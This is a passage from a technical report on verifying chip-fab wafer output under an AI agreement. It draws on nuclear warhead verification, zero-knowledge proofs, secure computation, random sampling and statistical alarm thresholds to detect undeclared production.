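*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes two ways to verify a warhead. The attribute approach measures a few characteristics, such as the mass of plutonium. The template approach compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A barrier in a fab could use either approach, checking attributes such as the number of passes and the size of the largest die, or comparing a reticle with an approved one.

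Both sides have to trust an information barrier. The fab needs to know that it leaks nothing, and the verifier needs to know that no hidden circuit turns the light green. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to check. For this reason, other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s.

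Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without software from about 500 parts, each about a centimetre in size. It counts neutrons that pass through an object during two agreed time windows and shows the number on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. The warhead's owner also puts a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam, so the counts don't reveal what the object is made of. In tests, the device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The team hasn't yet defined a procedure for certifying the parts, and someone could still swap one for a doctored copy.

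A fab's version could be even simpler if it only counted passes. A 24-bit counter can hold the example fab's 10.95 million passes a year, and even a 1980s computer could add up the wafer counts from the fab's 438,000 lot-passes (one lot going through a scanner once). Software that checked recipes or reticle designs would be much larger and much harder to inspect.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests two modern versions. The first is confidential computing, in which a processor runs code that both sides have reviewed on data that neither side shows the other, though the board doubts that this would hold up against every state. The second is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. For a fab, that could be one computer in a sealed room.

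Another method for warheads avoids recording the secret. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses film. The owner exposes two films with the negative image of the genuine warhead and seals them in boxes. The inspectors then place an object in front of each box and irradiate both. Suppose the genuine warhead lets through 30 units of radiation at some point. The owner has already exposed the film to 70 units there, so it ends up at 100, as it does everywhere else. A fake that lets through 45 units at that point leaves a spot at 115.

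If the inspectors choose which box goes with which object, an owner who prepared one film to suit a fake has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round. The chance of escaping detection in five rounds is 1 in 32. Inspectors who see two evenly grey films learn only that the objects match. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) confirmed key parts of a related method by experiment. American and Russian treaties have concentrated on missiles and bombers, so none of these methods has been tested under a real agreement.

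### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Secure computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose an agreement caps the combined monthly wafer output of three fabs, and none of the operators wants to reveal its own figure. Each operator splits its figure into three random pieces and sends one piece to each of three computers that different parties control.

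| Fab | Output | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12 | 31 | 7 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Sum | 150 | 61 | 54 | 35 |

Each computer publishes only its own sum, and the three sums add up to 150. In a real system the pieces are huge random numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the computers could recover a fab's output only if all three colluded. But fabs A and B could work out C's output without any computer's help by subtracting their own figures from the total.

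The method is most useful when two parties hold separate records of the same thing. ASML and the example fab could each enter a pass count for the year and learn only whether the counts agreed to within 1 per cent. If the fab entered 7.3 million and ASML entered 10.95 million, the check would fail without either side showing the verifier its figure.

### Committing to the year's lots

With zero-knowledge proofs, the fab can do the calculation alone and prove that the result is correct. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes the closest existing design. Each time a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change obeys the treaty. The other country can later ask to see selected parts of the record. The designers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A similar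 protocol for a fab would have three stages.

The fab first commits to its records, which fixes their contents without revealing them. To do this, it adds a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. Without the salt, a verifier could find the number of wafers in a lot by hashing every number from 1 to 25, the most a lot can contain, and seeing which result matched. The fab then combines the hashes in a hash tree and publishes the root.

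Next, the fab proves that the wafer counts in the sealed records add up to its declared total. In a toy example, the fab commits to a lot of *m* wafers by picking a secret number *r*, calculating 2ᵐ × 3ʳ, and publishing the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Lot | Wafers (secret) | Secret number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 18 |

The fab declares a total of nine wafers and reveals that its secret numbers add up to 12. The verifier multiplies the three commitments to get 432, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. It also calculates 2⁹ × 3¹², which leaves the same remainder. The match confirms the total without revealing the size of any lot. With numbers this small the fab could easily cheat, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to cheat.

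The fab could still lower the total by inventing a lot with −5 wafers. The multiplication would still work and give a total of four. A range proof prevents this. The fab writes each count as five binary digits and proves that every digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which, so the count must be between 0 and 31. To show that the count is no more than 25, the carrier's capacity, the fab does the same for the number of empty places. A lot of 24 wafers has the digits 11000, and its one empty place has the digits 00001. A lot of 27 would have −2 empty places, which five binary digits can't express.

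These toy commitments rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. A modern zero-knowledge proof can use ordinary hashes instead. The proof is a single file that lets the verifier confirm that the fab has records matching the published root, that the counts add up to the total, and that every count is between 0 and 25.

Governments may also disagree about which hash function to trust. Perry's design calculates an American hash and a Russian one for every record and puts them side by side, so a forger has to break both. An agreement with China could pair the American function with China's standard, SM3.

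### Opening a few lots at random

In the last stage, the fab opens some records for inspection. The fab must not know which records will be inspected while it can still change them, and the verifier must not be able to pick the lots of a customer it is curious about. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, solve both problems with a public network that produces a new random number every three seconds. The fab would register its commitment with several independent servers, and a random number published a few seconds later would determine which lots are inspected.

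A dishonest fab that disliked the selection could change one salt to get a new commitment, register that, and repeat until none of its false records were selected. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 records are false and an inspector opens 100, a fab with one attempt escapes detection 35 per cent of the time, while a fab with five hidden attempts escapes 88 per cent of the time. They propose agreeing on a name for each commitment in advance, such as "example fab, March". The servers accept only one commitment under each name, and the verifier asks them which one they hold. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

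In Perry's system each field of a record has its own salted hash, so a fab could show an inspector a lot's scanner, time and wafer count while keeping the recipe sealed. But some fields reveal information about others. For example, if a warhead's record shows maintenance and a location, its previous record must show the same location, because maintenance doesn't move the warhead. Similarly, if a fab opens the times of two successive layers for one lot, the inspector learns how fast the fab works.

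### How much computing a proof would take

Most of the work is in proving the hashes. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, using one step, called a compression, for each block. If a lot's record takes up to 87 bytes and its salt another 32, hashing the lot takes two compressions, and its share of the hash tree takes two more. The example fab's 438,000 lot-passes a year would then need about 1.75 million compressions.

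*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reports proving 42,000 SHA-256 compressions a second on one core of a laptop processor. At that speed, the fab could prove a year's hashing in 42 seconds. The table gives rough estimates for other systems, each on a single machine.

| System | Published speed | Time for one year's lots |
|---|---|---|
| Flock | 42,000 compressions a second | 42 seconds |
| Binius64 | 8 to 9 times slower than Flock | About 6 minutes |
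| General-purpose provers | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than ordinary computing | 40 minutes to 3 days |
| Ligetron | About 5 seconds to prove the hash of 2,048 bytes | About 3 days |
| Perry's warhead system | 37 minutes per record | 31 years |

Even Perry's system could keep up if the fab ran it on 31 machines. It is slow mainly because it has to prove two kinds of hash for every record, along with a long list of treaty rules. Perry suggests replacing SHA-256 with a hash function designed for such proofs, which could cut the work per hash by a factor of 200. Rothblum is wary of these functions because they are much less tested than SHA-256 and their structure has repeatedly helped attackers. With provers as fast as Flock, a fab has little reason to take that risk.

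These estimates leave out the addition and the range checks, which should take little computation compared with the hashing. Nobody has published a prover for fab records, so someone would have to write and test one. Rothblum calls Flock a research prototype and advises against using it in production yet.

Besides being fast, a proof system must hide the data, which a short, correct proof doesn't necessarily do. Of the 15 systems in the *Benchmarks Report* (2026), seven don't hide it. Only two, ProveKit and Ligetron, hide it, resist quantum computers and provide the usual 128-bit security. This may improve soon, because *VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, 2026) added secrecy to a fast hash-based system while increasing proving time by only about 3 per cent, though that system uses a different kind of arithmetic from Flock's.

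The mathematics behind these proofs is also not fully settled. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that researchers had disproved some of the conjectures behind a common family of them, which lowered their security. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation wrote that nearly all hash-based provers in use still need unproven conjectures to reach their full 128 bits of security. For a treaty, a weakness that let a fab forge proofs would matter mostly until someone fixed it, since the fab couldn't replace proofs it had already submitted. A weakness that exposed the records would be worse, because anyone who had kept the old proofs could use it to read those records.

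The verifier also has to check which claim the software proves. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, found that published comparisons often compare provers doing different tasks. Under a treaty, a missing line of code could mean the software proves only that every lot has at most 25 wafers, rather than between 0 and 25, which would again allow lots with negative wafer counts.

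### Getting true records into the proof

A proof can be valid even if the records behind it are false. If the example fab left out a third of its lots before committing to its records, the remaining lots would still add up to its false total. Inspectors wouldn't find the missing lots by opening committed ones at random, so they would still need to trace wafers from the factory floor back to the records.

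Perry argues that the American and Russian warhead databases are trustworthy because each country depends on its own. Errors could lead to a lost weapon, and maintaining a second, false database would take a lot of work. A fab also relies on its records to trace defects. But it could keep an accurate set for its engineers and commit to a shorter one. Keeping both sets would take much less work than maintaining a false history for every warhead.

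In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose capturing data for AI verification before its owner can edit it. Taps on every cable into and out of an AI data centre would hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would keep the data and would have to submit any part the verifier challenges to a separate facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier. The researchers calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent of the records with 96 per cent confidence.

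The signing box on the line between a scanner and its host could work in a similar way, but it would hash only thousands of messages a day instead of millions a second. The link to the verifier passes through an optical splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so a fab could confirm that the tap was sending only hashes and no recipes. The design also evens out the timing of the hashes, because a rigged tap could otherwise signal secrets through the pauses between them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

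The box would still accept fake messages from a computer imitating a scanner. Unlike in a data centre, the verifier couldn't catch this by having the work repeated.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend several largely independent layers of checks, including network taps, power sensors and whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. In a fab, electricity meters and wafer counters could be two of these layers. The paper also proposes small computing clusters, guarded by both sides, where software could examine challenged records. A fab would need a similar facility for disputes. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI training, has the operator commit to its records first and reveal random parts later, but it offers no privacy once a dispute begins. If fabs were audited this way, a rival state could start disputes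 just to see their records.

### Totals that leak and noise that hides

Totals that are safe to report once can reveal a customer's orders if the fab reports them every month. Suppose the example fab reports 300,000 passes for AI chips in May and 380,000 in June, and the trade press has written that a new customer's chip entered production on 1 June. If the other orders were steady, the new customer's order took 80,000 passes, or 4,000 wafers. A running total for the year reveals the same information, because anyone can subtract May's figure from June's to get the total for June.

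Pass-or-fail answers also leak information if the verifier can keep asking questions. It could ask whether the month's total was above 500,000 scanner passes, then above 750,000, and so on, halving the range each time. Twenty answers can distinguish more than a million possible totals, so they would reveal the fab's exact monthly total. An agreement should therefore fix the questions and the reporting dates in advance.

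The fab could also add random noise to each total. To hide the new customer, the noise would have to be about as large as the order, for example a random number between −80,000 and +80,000 passes. But that would also hide 4,000 undeclared wafers in a month, enough for about 240,000 large dies. Over a year most of the noise would cancel out, so the totals would expose a fab that hid 4,000 wafers every month, but they would also reveal the size of a steady customer's orders.

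The fab also shouldn't choose the noise by itself, since it could pick −80,000 every time. Each side could commit to a random number, then reveal it, and the noise would be the sum of the two, so neither side would control the result. Keeping noise out of the compliance check would be better still. The fab could publish a noisy total for everyone else and give the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that the exact total was below the cap.

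## Deciding whether a declaration holds

Even an honest fab's declaration will rarely match the verifier's estimate exactly. The verifier has to decide how large a difference is worth investigating, and what further evidence would make it a violation. The quantity to judge is the discrepancy:

discrepancy = estimated output − declared output

A positive discrepancy means the fab may have made wafers it didn't declare. Suppose the example fab's logs give an estimate of 547,500 finished wafers in a year, and the fab declares 540,000. The discrepancy is 7,500 wafers, or 1.4 per cent of the estimate. Whether that matters depends on how far off the estimate could be.

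### Adding up the errors

The table lists five reasons the estimate could be wrong. The error sizes are assumptions, since fabs rarely publish such figures. Each is a standard deviation, so the true error should be smaller than the listed size about two-thirds of the time.

| Source of error | What the verifier doesn't know exactly | Error in wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Rework | The rework rate, to within half a percentage point | 2,700 |
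| Scrap | Passes spent on scrapped wafers, to within 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Test wafers | Passes spent on tests, to within 44,000 | 2,200 |
| Unfinished stock | The average progress of 180,000 wafers, to within 0.45 of a pass | 4,050 |
| Clock differences | Which year a third of a day's output belongs to | 500 |

The last error could arise if the scanners' year ends at midnight but the stock count starts at 8 a.m.

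Independent errors partly cancel, because some will be too high and others too low. The usual way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

√(2,700² + 1,000² + 2,200² + 4,050² + 500²) ≈ 5,460 wafers

That is almost exactly 1 per cent of 547,500 (5,475). Adding the five errors directly would give 10,450, but that assumes they all point the same way. The stock error is the largest and has the most effect on the total. Halving it would lower the total to about 4,180, while perfect clocks would lower it only to 5,430.

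The calculation fails if the errors share a cause. If the verifier assumes 20 EUV exposures per wafer and the true average is 20.2, the estimate will be 1 per cent too high every month. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this a systematic error in its safeguards glossary, and notes that repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. A dishonest fab can also introduce errors deliberately. The agency warns that an operator could adjust entries such as discards until its books balance. A fab could do the same with its records of scrap and test wafers.

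### Setting the alarm

Nuclear inspectors have long had to judge differences like these. When a plant handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, its measured stock rarely matches its books exactly, and can be higher or lower. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual rule of raising an alarm when the difference exceeds two to three standard deviations.

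The alarm threshold depends on how many false alarms the verifier can tolerate. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at about 1 per cent. For a verifier concerned only with undeclared output, that puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, or about 12,740 wafers a year. The discrepancy of 7,500 wafers is well below this, and an honest fab would show a discrepancy of 7,500 or more in about one year out of 12.

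A high alarm level also lets some violations through:

| Wafers hidden in a year | Share of output | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5,475 | 1% | 9% |
| 10,950 | 2% | 37% |
| 16,425 | 3% | 75% |
| 21,900 | 4% | 95% |

A fab that hid a third of its output would certainly trigger the alarm if the verifier had a true pass total. Lowering the alarm to two standard deviations would raise the chance of catching a 2 per cent violation from 37 to 50 per cent but more than double the false alarms. Even at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a verifier that tested 30 honest fabs every month would get three or four false alarms a year, so an alarm should only start an inquiry.

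### Small amounts every month

A fab could try to stay below the alarm by hiding a little production at a time, which nuclear inspectors call protracted diversion. If the example fab's twelve monthly errors are independent and combine to 5,475 wafers over the year, each monthly error is 5,475 / √12, or about 1,580 wafers. The monthly alarm would then be at about 3,680 wafers.

If the fab hides 1,580 wafers every month, a test of any one month has only a 9 per cent chance of raising an alarm. Over a year the hidden wafers add up to 18,960, twelve times as many, while the error in the running total grows only by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. A test of the running total would therefore have an 87 per cent chance of catching the fab. Twelve separate monthly tests would have a 69 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm, but they would also raise at least one against an honest fab in 11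 per cent of years.

Results for consecutive months aren't independent, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If the fab counts 500 wafers too few at the end of May, its May figures will be off in one direction and its June figures in the other. Burr and colleagues found a strong link of this kind between successive balances in a simulated nuclear plant. Counting errors make monthly results jumpy, but they cancel in a running total, except for those in the first and last counts.

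Running totals have weaknesses too. A systematic error of 1 per cent adds to the total every month, so it looks just like a small, steady diversion. If the estimates have been too low for several years, the total will be well below zero, and the fab can hide enough wafers to make up the difference before the total turns positive.

Page's test deals with the second problem. Each month the verifier adds the new discrepancy to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 790 wafers and an alarm at 6,320, a fab that hid 1,580 wafers a month would typically set off the alarm after about eight months. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compares Page's test with other methods by how quickly they detect a loss and how well they detect a sudden one.

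The test also has no fixed end date for a cheat to plan around. Burr and colleagues show that tests confined to fixed periods are weaker against a diversion spread over several periods, so they favour making decisions on fixed dates while testing the data as they arrive.

### How many AI chips fit inside 1 per cent

An uncertainty of 5,475 wafers, though small for a fab this size, represents 328,500 reticle-sized die sites. Those sites would produce 65,700 working dies at a 20 per cent yield, the American Enterprise Institute's low estimate for SMIC's 5 nm process, and 197,100 at an assumed 60 per cent.

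Treaty proposals often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an NVIDIA processor with a single die almost as large as an exposure field. If each hidden die is worth one H100, very few wafers would be enough to reach the thresholds in current proposals. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set limits in operations per second, which are converted to H100-equivalents in the table at about 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100.

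| Threshold for one cluster | H100-equivalents | Wafers at 60% yield | Share of the fab's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 16 | Less than 1 | 0.0001% |
| Regulation, two other proposals | About 100 and 1,000 | 3 and 28 | 0.0005% and 0.005% |
| Prohibition, same two proposals | About 10,000 and 100,000 | 278 and 2,778 | 0.05% and 0.5% |

The fab could hide enough dies within its 1 per cent uncertainty to exceed every threshold in the table. At a 20 per cent yield, the working dies would still exceed all but the largest. Spreading the chips over several sites might not make them harmless, since Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run. The hidden dies would still need memory and packaging before anyone could use them, so monitors would have further chances to find them.

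Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with large plants. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium enough that a state might be able to build a bomb, and it expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in a reprocessing plant's material accounts. At a plant that handles about 50 kilograms a day, as in one of Burr and colleagues' examples, the uncertainty reaches 8 kilograms after 16 days. The agency therefore supplements the accounts with seals and cameras. A fab has one advantage over such a plant because wafers come in whole numbers.

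### Counting wafers one at a time

The IAEA expects the records and the stock to differ a little for material in bulk, such as powder. For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the two should match exactly, and any difference needs investigating.

Counting the individual wafers that received one late layer, instead of dividing the pass total by the exposures per wafer, removes the error from rework and most of the error from unfinished stock. Suppose the remaining errors are 300 wafers from mislabelled tests, 200 from scrap after that layer, 400 from wafers between that layer and the end of the process, and 500 from clocks. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 735 wafers, or 0.13 per cent of output.

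Clock differences are now the largest error. They can also be surprisingly large in nuclear plants. In a simulated tank that Burr and colleagues discuss, mismatches of between −1 and 2 per cent arose simply because the flow changed between recordings. A fab can avoid the problem by matching each wafer's identity across the year-end instead of comparing totals. That would reduce the combined error to about 540 wafers, a tenth of the original. At a 60 per cent yield, 540 wafers still hold about 19,400 working dies.

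Reaching the smaller thresholds would take a full account of every wafer:

missing wafers = opening stock + wafers started − wafers finished − scrap − closing stock

Suppose the example fab opens the month with 180,000 unfinished wafers, starts 45,600, finishes 45,000 and scraps 300. It should have 180,300 left. The fab reports 179,700, so it admits that 600 are missing. Inspectors then recount part of the stock and estimate that only 178,900 are there. By their estimate, the shortage is 1,400 wafers, and the fab had concealed 800 of them.

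A cheat could leave some of the missing wafers as an admitted loss and cover the rest with a false stock count, so that neither looked serious. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* therefore recommends a combined test, which adjusts the operator's own balance by the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspector's. The paper also extends the method to a series of periods in which the operator may have falsified data consistently. Like the layer counts, this test misses wafers that the fab left out of every record.

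### Checking lots at random

The verifier can also test individual entries by checking a random sample of lots. The formula is the same as for sampling chips. If a share f of lots have false records, checking n lots gives a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one of them. When f is 1 per cent, checking 300 lots gives a 95 per cent chance. The size of the fab barely changes the number of lots needed. For the example fab, which finishes 21,900 lots a year, a formula the IAEA uses for finite populations gives 298 lots for the same 95 per cent chance.

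The agency often accepts a lower chance of picking a false item. Its common verification levels aim for 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which here would mean picking 23, 70 or 230 lots. A lower level may be enough to deter a fab that expects many inspections, since it would have to avoid detection in all of them.

The rule assumes that every lot is equally likely to be chosen, and that the fab can't change the records after it learns which lots the verifier has picked. It also assumes that inspectors recognise every false lot they inspect. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and they need to inspect about 600 lots to bring it back to 95.

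A cheat could exploit that last assumption by putting one undeclared wafer in each false lot of 25. If inspectors examined one wafer per lot, their chance of finding an undeclared wafer in 300 lots would be only 11 per cent. Inspectors should instead examine every wafer in the lots they choose, or pick individual wafers at random from the whole fab.

Random checks are much less effective against small violations. The 278 wafers needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill 12 lots. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to check about 4,840 lots, more than a fifth of the year's output.

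### What to do after an alarm

An inquiry should begin with the cheapest and least intrusive steps, because most alarms will have innocent causes.

1. Ask the fab for an explanation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify it.
2. Request the underlying records, such as event logs, rework orders and scrap lists. The verifier should check them against hashes deposited before the alarm, since a question about March tells a cheat which files to change.
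3. Compare the explanation with other evidence, such as ASML's pass counts, laser wear and the records of etching machines.
4. Visit the fab to count wafers, inspect reticles and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be useful for checking claims about chip production.
5. Take wafers or finished chips to a laboratory and compare them with the declared designs.

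The verifier should skip ahead to a later step if the evidence for that step might otherwise disappear. The example fab finishes 60 lots a day, and inspectors can't sample wafers it has already shipped.

The visit could be the hardest step to arrange. Under the draft treaty, a state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours and can receive up to 20 a year. But each one needs consensus in the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Under the current wording, either country could block an inspection of its own fabs.

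Routine visits agreed in advance would avoid that vote. The IAEA already has a suitable method for nuclear fuel plants. Operators send frequent declarations to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the latest declaration with what they find. A fab could submit its daily wafer counts in the same way.

The agency also separates a discrepancy, which may have an innocent explanation, from an anomaly, which might result from a violation or prevent inspectors from reaching a conclusion. Refusing inspectors access they are entitled to can be an anomaly. A verifier of fabs should likewise be able to report, without accusing the fab of lying, that it couldn't confirm a declaration.

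### An innocent mismatch and a false declaration

Two invented months at the example fab show how an inquiry might separate an innocent discrepancy from a violation. In both months, the fab attributes the discrepancy to rework.

In March, the fab's scanners log 900,000 EUV passes. With 20 exposures per wafer and the usual 2 per cent rework, the verifier expects about 44,120 finished wafers, but the fab declares 40,180. The discrepancy of 3,940 exceeds the monthly alarm threshold of 3,680. The fab explains that a faulty batch of resist raised its rework rate to 12 per cent.

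The scanner logs support the fab's explanation that the extra passes were rework. These passes repeat layers on wafers that the scanners had already exposed, with the same reticles, and many follow a failed overlay measurement. The etching records are even better evidence, because a fab reworks a layer before etching it. A reworked layer is therefore exposed twice but etched only once, while a hidden wafer would need etching after every layer. The etching machines should have handled about 804,000 wafer-layers if the declaration is true, or about 882,000 if the fab made 44,120 wafers. They logged 804,000, and the resist supplier, a foreign company, confirms that it recalled the batch, so the verifier accepts the declaration.

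In April the fab declares 45,000 wafers, 15,000 with an AI chip and 30,000 with a phone chip. The total matches the logs, so the discrepancy test does not flag it. But on one late layer that every wafer should receive once, the AI chip's reticle exposed 18,000 wafers and the phone chip's only 27,000. The fab says it had to rework 3,000 of the AI wafers.

That would explain the extra AI exposures but not the missing phone exposures. The log also shows 18,000 AI wafers, with no repeats and no unusual overlay failures, and the etching machines processed the same number. Inspectors visit and choose 29 wafers at random from those declared as phone chips, and find that three are AI wafers. A sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one AI wafer if a tenth of the declared phone wafers are really AI wafers.

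| Evidence | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers behind the extra passes | Already exposed on the same layer | 3,000 additional AI wafers |
| Overlay measurements | Many failures before the repeats | Nothing unusual |
| Etching records | No extra wafers | 3,000 more AI wafers than declared |
| Light, resist and electricity | Consistent with the pass total | Consistent with the pass total |
| Evidence from outside the logs | Supplier recalled the resist | Sampled "phone" wafers carry AI chips |

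Light, resist and electricity don't help in either month, because the scanners really did make all the passes they logged.

The April declaration is wrong by 3,000 wafers, or about 108,000 working AI dies at a 60 per cent yield. It might have begun as a mistake if, for instance, someone submitted the production plan from before a customer changed its order. In that case the fab could have corrected the figures when the verifier first asked, and its invoices would have shown 18,000 AI wafers all along. Instead the fab gave an explanation that its own records contradict, which is a much stronger reason to suspect concealment than the original mismatch.
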